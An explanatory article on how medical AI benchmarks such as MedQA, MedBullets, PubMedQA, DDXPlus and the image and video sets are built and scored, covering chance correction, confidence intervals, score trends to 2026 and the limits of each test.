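# Accuracy of medical AI benchmarks on text, image and video questions

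## The nine question sets and how their scores are calculated

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with recorded answers, called the answer key. Researchers put the questions to an AI model and report its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match the key. For example, a model that gets 1,018 of 1,273 questions right has an accuracy of 80%.

Nine public question sets recur in this work. MedQA, MedBullets, PubMedQA, DDXPlus and the JAMA clinical cases contain only text. PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MIMIC-CXR pair each written question with a medical image, a format called visual question answering (VQA). MedVidQA pairs its questions with videos. A question's modality is the kind of input it supplies (text only, image plus text, or video plus text).

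Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, introduced MedQA with the case of a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip abroad. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the cause are lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the answer key gives chlamydia. An image question in *PMC-VQA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows an ultrasound scan with the stiffness of a lymph node in colour, and asks whether blue, red, green or yellow marks the harder area in the strain image. The answer is blue, although another scan in the same figure marks hardness in red. The video example is from *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), which ran the nine sets and a tenth side by side. It asks how to do a corner stretch for neck pain.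 Most people could pick the right answer without the video, as the options are touching one's toes, jumping jacks, push-ups, and leaning into a corner with the elbows at shoulder height.

### From a model's output to an accuracy figure

Most of the models are large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to continue the text a user supplies, called the prompt. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the prompt contains a line of instruction, the question and the lettered options, and any image or video is supplied with it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the MedBullets and JAMA sets, includes its prompts in full. The GPT-4 template ends with the start of the model's reply, the word "Answer" and an open bracket, so that the most likely next character is a letter.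 The templates for Llama 2 and PaLM 2 ask directly for a letter in a fixed format.

A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts several solved questions before the real one. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, with or without worked examples. Chen and colleagues did this in two stages: they asked the model to go through the options step by step, then fed the resulting passage back and asked for a single letter. GPT-4's accuracy on four-option MedQA questions rose from 78.6% to 82.6%. Its accuracy on the JAMA cases barely changed (67.3% and 67.1%), and Llama 3's fell from 66.1% to 64.2%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that current models reason step by step without being asked, because they were trained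 to. A zero-shot score from 2026 therefore often reflects step-by-step reasoning, which a zero-shot score from 2023 usually does not.

A script then has to find the answer in the output. This is easy when the output is one letter and harder when the answer follows a page of reasoning. Chen and colleagues found outputs that chose "None of the above", invented an extra option or chose several options at once, and they counted all of these as errors. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues let models write free text and then tried to match it to one of the four options. GPT-4, working without the images, scored 21.1% that way, compared with about 25% for blind guessing. Its long sentences often failed to match any option.

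The last step is to average the scores over the test split, the portion of a dataset that its builders hold back from training. Jin and colleagues set aside 80% of MedQA's 12,723 English questions for training, 10% for development and 10%, or 1,273 questions, for testing. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the simplest version of the full procedure in September 2026. They gave fourteen models the same prompt, set randomness to zero, extracted the chosen option, compared it with the key and divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions.

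Nananukul and Kejriwal calculated averages across four benchmarks by pooling all 3,076 questions, so larger benchmarks count for more. Qwen 3.7 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 88.3% this way. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would give 87.0%.

### The nine sets

The test sizes in the table come from Kim and colleagues, except those for DDXPlus and PMC-VQA. The exact count for DDXPlus comes from *CLIMB* (2026), a newer benchmark that draws on the same records. For PMC-VQA, Zhang and colleagues checked 2,000 test questions by hand and left a larger first test set unchecked.

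| Set | Modality | Source of the questions | Answer format | Test questions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Text | US medical licensing exam, real and practice questions | 4 options (a 5-option version exists) | 1,273 | 25% (20% with 5 options) |
| MedBullets | Text | Study website for the later steps of the same exam | 4 or 5 options | 308 | 25% or 20% |
| PubMedQA | Text | Titles and abstracts of biomedical papers | Yes, no or maybe | 500 | 33.3% |
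| DDXPlus | Text | Computer-generated patient records | One disease from a list | 134,529 | 2.0% if all 49 diseases are on the list |
| JAMA clinical cases | Text | Real cases from the JAMA journals' Clinical Challenge feature | 4 options | 1,524 | 25% |
| PathVQA | Image + text | Captions in pathology textbooks and an online image library | Yes or no (the other half of the set takes free text) | 3,391 yes/no | 50% |
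| PMC-VQA | Image + text | Captions of figures in open-access papers | 4 options | 2,000 checked; 50,000 unchecked | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Image + text | Chest X-rays from a Boston hospital | Closed answers | 1,531 | 50% on a yes/no question; otherwise varies |
| MedVidQA | Video + text | Health instruction videos | 4 options, which GPT-4 wrote | 155 | 25% |

These counts vary between papers. *MedPAIR* (2025) uses 1,034 JAMA cases and 298 MedBullets questions, while Nananukul and Kejriwal scored 303 MedBullets questions. *H-DDx* (2025) samples 730 DDXPlus cases to save money. *Path-RAG* (2024) evaluates only the 3,370 free-text questions in the PathVQA test set, and Kim and colleagues use only the yes/no ones, so their PathVQA scores have no questions in common. Kim and colleagues also describe MedQA as a five-option set in one place and a four-option set in another, which changes the accuracy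 expected by chance from 20% to 25%.

### Chance level, majority baseline and chance-corrected score

Chance level is the average accuracy of random guessing. If every question has the same number of options, it is one divided by that number. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) contains generated patients with 49 different diseases, and a random guess among all 49 is right about 2% of the time. But the sample DDXPlus patient that Kim and colleagues print has only two options, bronchitis and whooping cough, so a random guess is right half the time.

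The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the set. It equals chance level only if the correct answers are evenly spread across the options. The yes/no answers in *PathVQA* are nearly even, with 8,145 "yes" and 8,189 "no" (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). In *PubMedQA*, 55.2% of the answers are "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe" (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), so always answering "yes" scores 55.2% against a chance level of 33.3%. The paper also reports macro-F1, which scores the three answers separately and averages the results. Always answering "yes" gets only 23.7% on that measure. The lettered options in PMC-VQA are also uneven. B is correct about 31% of the time and D only 16%, so always choosing B beats chance by about six points.

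The chance-corrected score rescales accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The formula above assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If the chance level is *c*, the model's accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the formula.

A hypothetical model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly on a yes/no set and 140 of 200 on a four-option set has 70% accuracy on each. Its chance-corrected scores are (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 on the yes/no set and (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 on the four-option set. If the correct answer to 130 of the 200 yes/no questions is "yes", always answering "yes" would give 65% accuracy, five points below the model. The chance-corrected score does not account for this because it assumes a chance level of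 50%.

The correction also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which is crude. A model may rule out two options and guess between the others, or choose a distractor, a wrong option that looks right. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MedQA and got 78.6% with four options and 74.2% with five. If blind guessing explained the whole difference, the corrected scores would agree. They are 0.72 and 0.68, which suggests that the extra distractor drew more wrong answers than blind guessing would produce, though each figure comes from a single run and part of the gap may be noise. The correction makes scores on yes/no and four-option sets more comparable, but it cannot adjust for how hard the questions are.

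### How far luck can move a score

A benchmark holds a limited number of questions, and a different draw of similar questions would give a somewhat different score. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy *p* (as a fraction) on *n* questions is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% confidence interval is calculated as if the questions were a random draw from a larger pool. About 95 in every 100 such draws would give an interval that contains the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

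For an accuracy of 80% on 50 questions, the standard error is 0.057 and the margin is 11.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 69% to 91%. At the same accuracy, the margin is 6.3 points on MedVidQA's 155 questions, 3.5 on PubMedQA's 500 and 2.2 on MedQA's 1,273, where the interval is about 78% to 82%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a set with roughly 25 times as many questions has a margin one-fifth as large. The MDAgents figures have wide margins because Kim and colleagues tested 50 questions per set, whatever the size of the full set.

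Larger samples still don't separate models with similar scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal report a best MedQA score of 94.7%, with an interval of 93.3% to 95.8%. Their best MedBullets score is 89.1%, with a wider interval of 85.1% to 92.1% because that set has only 303 questions. They treat their four leading models, whose intervals overlap on every benchmark, as a single tier.

The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, a model with 49 right out of 50 would get an upper limit of 101.9%. Nananukul and Kejriwal's limits match the Wilson interval, a variant that always stays between 0% and 100%. When two systems answer the same questions, McNemar's test can detect smaller differences than a comparison of their intervals can. It uses only the questions that exactly one of the two systems gets right.

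The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It doesn't cover the effects of a different prompt, errors in the answer key, questions the model saw in training, or the order of the options. Option order seems to matter little for these sets, though. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the options of the five-option MedBullets questions, GPT-4's score went from 60.7% to 59.1%, well within the margin of error for 308 questions.

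### Modality and task type

Question sets with the same modality (the type of input) can differ greatly in task type (what the model has to do with that input). For example, MedQA and PubMedQA both consist of text questions with a short list of possible answers. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) classes MedQA as "open domain", meaning that the model must supply the medical knowledge itself, and PubMedQA as "closed domain", meaning that the answer has to come from the abstract in the prompt.

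A small change to the input can change the task while the modality stays the same. When Jin and colleagues built PubMedQA, one annotator read each abstract without its conclusion and matched the final label 78.0% of the time, while another, who could also read the conclusion, matched it 90.4% of the time. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) removes the whole abstract, so the system has to find evidence before weighing it.

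The task in DDXPlus and many of the JAMA cases is to make a diagnosis, while in other JAMA cases it is to decide what the doctor should do next. In the three image sets, it is mostly to say what a picture shows. In the original MedVidQA, it is to find the stretch of video that answers a question. MedVidQA became a multiple-choice test only when Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write options for it. The answer format can affect scores as much as the task does. On PathVQA, the best of the early models that He and colleagues tested got 68.2% of the yes/no questions right, but its free-text answers about the same collection of images matched the answer key exactly 2.9% of the time.

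Chen and colleagues made text-only sets by removing the images from the JAMA and MedBullets questions, so the "text-only" label needs some care. One MedBullets question that Kim and colleagues print, about a newborn with abnormal feet, still refers to the findings in "Figure A", which a text-only prompt does not include.

The nine sets differ in both modality and task type, and no text set has a counterpart that poses the same task with images or video. If a model scores 90% on MedQA and 65% on PathVQA, the gap may be due to the images or to the switch from exam knowledge to describing a slide. Random guessing would also score differently on the two sets.

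## Exam questions and research abstracts: MedQA, MedBullets and PubMedQA

MedQA and MedBullets contain the kind of question that people face on the way to a US medical licence. PubMedQA consists of research abstracts, and a careful reader with no medical training could get some of it right, because the evidence is in the prompt. The scores have also moved very differently. The best MedQA result on the full test set rose from 36.7% in 2020 to 94.7% in September 2026, while the best PubMedQA result has hardly changed since 2023. (The lead authors of the two papers share a surname: Di Jin led the work on MedQA and Qiao Jin the work on PubMedQA.)

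### The construction of MedQA

Jin and colleagues gathered questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, including both real exam questions and mock tests that anyone could read online. They removed duplicates and split the rest at random. Most papers use "MedQA" to mean the 1,273 test questions from the US exam.

The US questions originally had five options. To comply with fair-use rules on copyrighted text, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four. The five-option version is still in circulation. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, describe the US test set as having five options but use the four-option version to keep the same format across their benchmarks. One of the two sample questions in the original MedQA paper has four options and the other has five.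 GPT-4 scored 4.4 points lower with five options than with four when Chen and colleagues tried both, so a MedQA score is incomplete without the number of options. How much easier the deletion makes a question depends on whether it removed the most tempting wrong answer or one that nobody would have picked.

Jin and colleagues classified 100 of the US questions and found that 98 described a patient's case and two asked for a single fact. In the exam from mainland China, 75 out of 100 asked for a single fact.

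One sample question describes a 57-year-old man who has had two months of weakness on his right side. His forearm muscles have wasted and the arm's reflexes are weak, but his right leg is stiff and has an abnormal foot reflex. The question asks what is most likely associated with the cause. To answer it, the reader has to recognise this mix of signs as ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and then recall that mutations in a gene called SOD1 cause some inherited cases. One of the wrong options is SMN1, the gene behind a different disease of the same kind of cell. The answer options also help, and models do much worse when researchers hide them.

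Jin and colleagues chose not to give a human score for MedQA because, they explain, examinees vary too much, with the best students getting almost full marks and weaker ones failing. The two human figures that now accompany MedQA results, 87% for experts and 60% for a pass, come from later work. Nananukul and Kejriwal took them from an evaluation that predates their own paper. A model that "exceeds expert level" on MedQA has scored above 87%.

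### MedQA scores from 2020 to 2026

The first systems tested on MedQA could search 18 English medical textbooks, which Jin and colleagues had split into 231,581 paragraphs. The simplest search method combined the question with each answer option, sent the result to a search engine, and picked the option that best matched the textbooks. A tuned version of this scored 36.1%. The best neural system passed the retrieved paragraphs to BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, and scored 36.7%. The margin of error at that level is about 2.6 points, so BioBERT gave no measurable improvement. Most of the other neural models did worse than the search engine.

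Two medical experts checked 100 questions and found enough evidence in the textbooks to answer 88 of them. The search often failed to find such evidence. When doctors looked at its top 25 paragraphs for 100 questions, they found full evidence for 24 and nothing useful for 68. Patients with common symptoms matched descriptions of many diseases. If a question needed a diagnosis first and a treatment second, the search tended to find text about the diagnosis only.

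Later systems avoided this problem because the model itself held most of the knowledge. Nananukul and Kejriwal list the results from 2022 and 2023 beside those from their own runs in September 2026.

| Year | System | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Textbook search alone | 36.1% |
| 2020 | Textbook search with BioBERT | 36.7% |
| 2022 | Best model with extra training on the task | 50.3% |
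| 2022 | Codex, an OpenAI model, with five worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 60.2% |
| 2023 | Llama 2 70B, with step-by-step reasoning | 62.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google | 86.5% |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B (released in 2024) | 67.5% |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% each |

The rows before 2026 come from different studies with different prompts, which can change a score by several points. GPT-4 is at 86.1% in the table, but it scored only 78.6% when Chen and colleagues asked it directly for the answer letter. Prompting could explain much of a five-point difference between two systems, but it can't explain the 58-point rise since 2020.

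All fourteen models in the 2026 runs passed the 60% mark, and ten beat GPT-4's 2023 score. Model size matters less than it did. Qwen 3.5 9B scores 24 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which came out 20 months earlier and has about the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Both are small enough to run on hardware that a hospital already owns.

Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each got 1,205 of the 1,273 questions right, so the full set leaves little room to separate strong models. Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve main models all solved the same 668 questions, or 52% of the set, and had just 12 misses in common.

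### OpenEvidence's perfect score

OpenEvidence makes a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors. It had 1.12 million verified US clinicians as users in September 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Bruce (2026) reported on 8 September that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

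Darwin is a research preview open only to institutional partners, research collaborators and academic researchers, and is not the product that those clinicians use. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered 660 questions, about half of the 1,273 in the standard test set, and got every one right. The article does not report how OpenEvidence chose the 660, or whether they had four or five answer options.

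Three general-purpose models did almost as well on the same questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two wrong answers), Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% (five) and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (six). Darwin's two-question lead over Claude Fable 5 has a *p*-value of 0.5 under McNemar's test, so two equally good models would often differ by that much. Its six-question lead over GPT-5.6 Sol has a *p*-value of about 0.03. The 95% Wilson interval for Darwin's perfect score on 660 questions runs from 99.4% to 100%, so its true accuracy could be slightly below 100%.

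The 660 questions may also be easier than the full set of 1,273, or contain fewer disputed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got six of the 660 wrong. It would have got about 35 wrong if it had made errors at the rate its sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did on the full set. Sol may be the better model, but a random 660 would include about six of the 12 questions that all of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models got wrong, and a perfect score requires matching the answer key on those too. The four scores above 99% could result from stronger models, a selection that left out disputed questions, or test questions in the training data, and the scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

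The company's actual product scored much lower in an earlier test. In June 2026 a team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that included 500 MedQA questions. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, OpenEvidence scored 89.6%, a rival tool for doctors called UpToDate Expert AI scored 88.4%, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%. Darwin is a newer and different system, so these results don't contradict its 100%, but that score is a poor guide to the accuracy a doctor using the product in June would have got.

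OpenEvidence had also announced a score of 100% in 2025, but on a different test, which another research team had put together in 2023 from an official sample of US licensing-exam questions. The two announcements are easy to confuse because MedQA also consists of licensing-exam questions.

The company cautioned that the benchmarks behind the 2026 results test a model working alone. In practice, it wrote, such tools are "an aid to clinical judgment rather than a substitute for it".

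### MedBullets

MedBullets is a much smaller set of 308 questions that Chen and colleagues took from a study website of the same name, which had been posting them publicly since April 2022. The questions follow the style of Steps 2 and 3 of the US licensing exam, which concentrate on diagnosing and managing patients, while MedQA draws on the whole exam, including the basic science of Step 1. Chen and colleagues released MedBullets in four-option and five-option versions, with expert explanations of the answers. They graded the models' own explanations against the expert ones.

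A typical MedBullets question describes a case and asks for the most likely cause or the best next step. One describes a nine-hour-old girl with a diffuse scalp swelling that was not there at birth, and asks which space in the layers of the scalp it affects. As in MedQA, the reader has to identify the unnamed condition and then recall something about it. MedBullets has no published human score, so a claim that a model beats doctors on it is unsupported.

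All fourteen models in the September 2026 runs scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. Their MedBullets scores ranged from 57.4% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 89.1% (GPT-5.6 Luna), and the drop from MedQA ranged from 5.5 to 16.2 points. It averaged 7.7 points for the six larger models and 12.3 for the six smaller ones. The confidence intervals for the best model on each set do not overlap, so the small size of MedBullets does not explain the drop. The number of options does not explain it either, because Nananukul and Kejriwal used four for both sets.

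The most likely explanation is that the MedBullets questions are harder and separate the models more. Only 33% of them were solved by all twelve main models, against 52% for MedQA. But only five questions (1.7%) were missed by all twelve, so at least one model could solve most of the hard ones. The gap between a company's larger and smaller models was also wider on MedBullets (13.4 points) than on MedQA (8.8 points). One would expect these results if the questions require more steps of reasoning or less common knowledge, whereas a test full of faulty questions would lower every model's score by about the same amount.

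Another possible explanation is that MedQA questions appeared more often in the models' training data, because MedQA has been public since 2020 and its questions were online before that. The evidence for this is weak. When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct a question from its options alone, Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 29.4% of the MedBullets questions and 26.8% of all the questions in the test, so MedBullets does not appear to be less familiar to that model.

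Some questions still refer to images that Chen and colleagues removed. This must lower accuracy somewhat, because a model has to guess what the image showed or answer without it.

The best score puts a rough limit on how much missing figures can matter. GPT-5.6 Luna missed 33 of the 303 questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal scored. If every miss came from a question that nobody could answer without its figure, and the model guessed blindly on all such questions and got a quarter of them right, there would be 44 such questions, or 14.5% of the set. The true share is probably well below that, since the model must have missed some questions for other reasons, and a written case often contains enough to answer without the picture. The limit would be looser if the model remembered some answers from training. Missing figures might therefore account for a good part of the 5.5 points that the best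 models lose. They don't explain the 16.2 points that MedGemma 4B loses nearly as well, since the same figures were missing for every model.

GPT-4 had the same weakness two years earlier, scoring 13.5 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA in Chen and colleagues' five-option runs. The leading models have more than halved that gap, and MedBullets now distinguishes them from smaller models better than MedQA does.

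### PubMedQA: a title, an abstract and a verdict

PubMedQA's questions come from research papers. Jin and colleagues noticed that about 760,000 articles in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical literature, have a question as their title. Around 120,000 of those also have an abstract with labelled parts, such as objective, methods, results and conclusion, so the title can serve as the question and the conclusion as the authors' answer.

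One example uses a paper whose title asks whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The model receives the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and has to answer yes, no or maybe. The abstract covers 221 patients who had the operation between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of those who took statins and 33% of those who did not (*p* = 0.005). The answer key gives "yes", and the missing conclusion also favours statins.

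PubMedQA requires a model to read a study's results and decide what they indicate. Jin and colleagues found that, of 200 questions they examined, 57.5% required a comparison between groups of patients, as in the statin example, and 96.5% involved reasoning about numbers. In 21%, the abstract gave only the numbers, with no phrase such as "significantly lower" to interpret them. Medical knowledge helps with the vocabulary, but the model does not need to know beforehand whether statins work.

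In this set, "yes" means that the paper's results indicate it for the patients studied. If the question is whether patients benefit from a drug, a significant difference between the treated and control groups makes the answer "yes", even if some patients did not benefit. "Maybe" applies when the paper finds the answer true under some conditions and false under others, or when the question covers several treatments and only some worked. Jin and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, "maybe" would fit most research questions, but labelling them that way would have made the test trivial.

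Two medical students labelled the questions. One saw the conclusion and mostly had to read the answer from it, which the paper calls the reasoning-free setting. The other saw only what a model sees, which it calls the reasoning-required setting. If their answers matched, that answer became the label. Otherwise they discussed the question and dropped it if they could not agree. They also discarded about half of the titles they looked at because these could not be answered with yes, no or maybe. This produced 1,000 labelled questions, of which 500 form the test set. For training, there are also 61,200 unlabelled questions and 211,300 that a program made from ordinary titles.

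The human reference score of 78.0% comes from the same exercise and is the accuracy of the student who worked without the conclusion. Nananukul and Kejriwal list it as the human-expert figure, which is a generous description of one medical student's performance. The score is also unusual because the student helped decide the labels. Jin and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on human performance, because several annotators together usually do better than one.

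The best model in the 2019 paper, a version of BioBERT that was first trained on the automatically generated questions, reached 68.1% accuracy, about 13 points above the majority baseline of 55.2%.

### The PubMedQA plateau

By 2022, Codex and the best specially trained model had both reached 78.2% on PubMedQA, the level of the human reference. GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023. Qwen 3.7 Plus, the best of the fourteen models in September 2026, scored 81.6%, which is two more right answers out of 500. Over the same three years, the best MedQA score in the table above rose by about eight points.

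The 2026 PubMedQA scores are also close together, ranging from 74.8% to 81.6% with an average of 78.1%, while the same models' MedQA scores span 27 points. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model on the other sets, got 77.8% on PubMedQA, which ties with DeepSeek V4 Flash and beats the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro (76.0%). Larger models beat smaller ones from the same company by only 1.3 points on average. Whatever improves models' medical exam scores has almost no effect on their PubMedQA scores. The highest of fourteen such similar scores also tends to overstate that model's accuracy, because a little luck is enough to come first.

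A common-sense explanation is that the labels are uncertain. If two careful readers often disagree about whether a paper supports "yes" or "maybe", even a very good model can't match the answer key much more often than the readers match each other.

The labelling figures support part of this. On the 500 test questions, the student who had not seen the abstract's conclusion differed from the final label 110 times, and the student who had seen it differed 48 times. When the two students' first answers matched, that answer automatically became the label, so these differences arose only on questions where they had first disagreed. They therefore disagreed on between 110 and 158 questions, or 22% to 32% of the test set. They settled these questions by discussion, and another pair of students might have settled some of them differently.

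The errors of the 2026 models support the same conclusion, but more weakly than they seem to. All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models missed the same 42 PubMedQA questions, or 8.4% of the set, compared with 0.9% for MedQA. One asks whether a certain measure of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. All twelve models answered "yes", but the answer key says "maybe". Another asks whether the Barthel index, a score of everyday abilities, is adequate by itself to measure outcome after a stroke. All twelve answered "no", but the key says "yes". Nananukul and Kejriwal found that many of the PubMedQA cases depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". They also noted that at least eight models usually agreed on the same wrong answer, but this is weak evidence on a three-way question. Once all twelve have missed, only two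 answers are left, and if each model picked between them at random, eight or more would still agree about 39% of the time.

But disagreement over labels does not limit scores to 78%, or to 82%. Even if no model could get the 42 questions that every model missed, the maximum would be 91.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus missed 92 questions, 50 of which at least one other model got right. Some of those 50 may be toss-ups that a different model happened to win, and others are presumably plain mistakes. The student who could read the conclusions matched the key on 90.4% of questions, so someone with the right information can recover most of the labels. Uncertain labels can account for roughly the ten points between that student and a perfect score, which leaves another nine points between the student and Qwen 3.7 Plus.

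The missing conclusion may well explain much of that gap. An abstract's conclusion gives the researchers' judgement of which result matters most and how far to trust it, which readers can't always work out from the numbers. The human reader who didn't see the conclusions scored 12.4 points lower than the one who did, although they were two different people. BioBERT showed a similar drop under the same training schedule, scoring 80.8% with the conclusions and 66.9% without them. PubMed abstracts are public, but if models remembered the conclusions from training, their scores should drift up towards 90%, and that hasn't happened.

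The labelling rules may also lower current models' scores. They count a significant difference between groups as a plain "yes" and reserve "maybe" for mixed results. The 2019 models learned this convention from labelled examples, but a current model tested without the rules or examples has to infer it. Since 11% of the answers are "maybe", a model that uses the word differently could lose several points without misreading any study.

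On balance, uncertain labels explain why PubMedQA scores can't approach 100%, and they probably help explain why strong and weak models score so close together, but they don't explain on their own why scores stopped near 80%. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not have clinicians review the disputed questions. A better test would be to have several new readers label the 500 questions, with and without the conclusions, and measure how often they match the key and one another. If new readers also match the key about 90% of the time with the conclusions and about 80% without them, then current models are already close to the highest score this task allows.

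## Diagnosis from written cases: DDXPlus and JAMA clinical cases

DDXPlus and the JAMA clinical cases both describe patients in writing. A computer program generated every DDXPlus patient from tables of diseases and symptoms. The JAMA cases describe real patients treated by doctors, and the journals published these cases because they were difficult, so accuracy on the two sets is not directly comparable.

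### How DDXPlus makes a patient

Fansi Tchango and colleagues built DDXPlus to train telemedicine software that asks patients about their symptoms and medical history, then suggests diseases for a doctor to consider. At that stage doctors usually work with a differential diagnosis, a short list of diseases that could explain the patient's complaint. Earlier public datasets of this kind recorded only one disease per patient, but DDXPlus also records the differential diagnosis.

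DDXPlus draws on a knowledge base that the company Dialogue Health Technologies compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers. It covers 440 diseases and records how common each one is and how likely each symptom and risk factor is, by age, sex and region. DDXPlus uses the 49 diseases linked to cough, sore throat or breathing problems, with 110 symptoms and 113 "antecedents" (facts about medical history and risk factors). These diseases include heart attack, panic attack, anaemia, HIV infection and Ebola.

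Each patient takes four steps:

1. The program draws an age and a sex from census figures for New York State. It gives one patient in four a recent trip to a randomly chosen region of the world.
2. It draws a disease according to how common that disease is for the patient's age, sex and region.
3. It draws symptoms and antecedents according to how likely they are with that disease at that age and sex.
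4. A rule-based diagnosis system, which the company had already built from the same knowledge base for its telemedicine platform, receives all of these facts and returns a differential diagnosis with a probability for each disease.

The first three steps amount to one formula, in which the bar means "given":

p(patient) = p(age) × p(sex) × p(region) × p(disease | age, sex, region) × p(symptoms and antecedents | disease, age, sex)

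*CLIMB* counts 1,292,579 patients in DDXPlus, including 1,025,602 for training. The average patient has ten symptoms and between three and four antecedents.

### Why the answers reflect the generator's rules

Fansi Tchango and colleagues changed the real disease frequencies in DDXPlus, raising every rate below 10% to 10% and cutting every rate above 100% to 100% (a rate can exceed 100% if people catch the disease more than once a year). Without the upper limit, colds and similar infections, viral sore throat and anaemia would have accounted for more than half of the patients. With both limits, the most common disease for a given age, sex and region is at most ten times as likely to come up as the rarest one possible for that group. A doctor who sensibly favours common diseases would therefore lose marks on these patients.

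The symptoms are also simpler than real ones. Once the program has chosen a disease, it draws symptoms independently unless the knowledge base links them, whereas symptoms in real patients tend to get worse together. Pain intensity is a random number within three points of the average for the disease.

The fourth step, which matters most, removes a patient from the dataset if the rule-based system leaves the patient's disease off its list or is still asking questions after 30 turns. The dataset therefore excludes some of the cases on which a better diagnostician would outperform the company's rules. The generator and the rule-based system also share a knowledge base, so a mistake in it would affect both the patient and the answer, and a model with more accurate medical knowledge would score lower.

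The dataset also has two answer keys, the disease that the program chose for each patient and a rule-based ranked list of diseases. The chosen disease is first on the list for a little over 70% of patients. A model that reproduced the list perfectly and answered with the first disease on it would therefore name the chosen disease with an accuracy of just over 70%.

Systems trained on the records do far better. AARLC, one of two small interviewing systems that Fansi Tchango and colleagues adapted, ranked the chosen disease first for 99.2% of test patients when they trained it to find that disease. It gathered about seven facts per patient and found only a third of the patient's symptoms and antecedents. Real diagnosis is rarely that easy, and AARLC most likely did so well because it had learned the patient generator's statistics from a million examples.

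### Scoring the list and the interview

Accuracy was a minor part of the original scoring. For each patient, let *Y* be the set of diseases on the rule-based list and *Ŷ* the set that a system predicts, after removing diseases with a probability of 1% or less from both. Then

recall = (diseases in both *Y* and *Ŷ*) / (diseases in *Y*)

precision = (diseases in both *Y* and *Ŷ*) / (diseases in *Ŷ*)

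F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Evidence recall is the share of the patient's actual symptoms and antecedents that the system found by asking. Two other measures are whether the chosen disease is anywhere on the predicted list and whether it is at the top. The paper averages each measure over all patients and also reports interview length.

One sample patient is a 79-year-old woman with stabbing chest pain and symptoms that get worse with exertion. She smokes, has chronic lung disease and has had a collapsed lung before. The program assigned her another collapsed lung (spontaneous pneumothorax) as the actual diagnosis. That condition comes last of seven on the rule-based list of possible diagnoses, at 6%, behind unstable angina (26%), stable angina (20%), a possible heart attack (16%), acid reflux, inflammation around the heart and an irregular heartbeat.

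Fansi Tchango and colleagues report what their two systems predicted for this patient. A version of AARLC trained on the lists of possible diseases predicted all seven diseases on her list, plus a blood clot in the lung. A version of BASD trained on a single disease per patient predicted only the collapsed lung. AARLC found ten of the twelve facts in her record, and BASD found all twelve.

| Measure | AARLC (eight diseases) | BASD (collapsed lung only) |
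|---|---|---|
| Recall | 7/7 = 1.00 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Precision | 7/8 = 0.88 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Evidence recall | 10/12 = 0.83 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| Chosen disease on the list | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen disease at the top | No | Yes |

By accuracy alone, BASD is right about this patient and AARLC is wrong. But BASD's answer leaves out a possible heart attack in a 79-year-old smoker with chest pain. A doctor who commented on the case wanted a much more thorough check of her heart. The doctor rated the BASD and AARLC interviews the best of the four in the paper and would have liked a combination of them.

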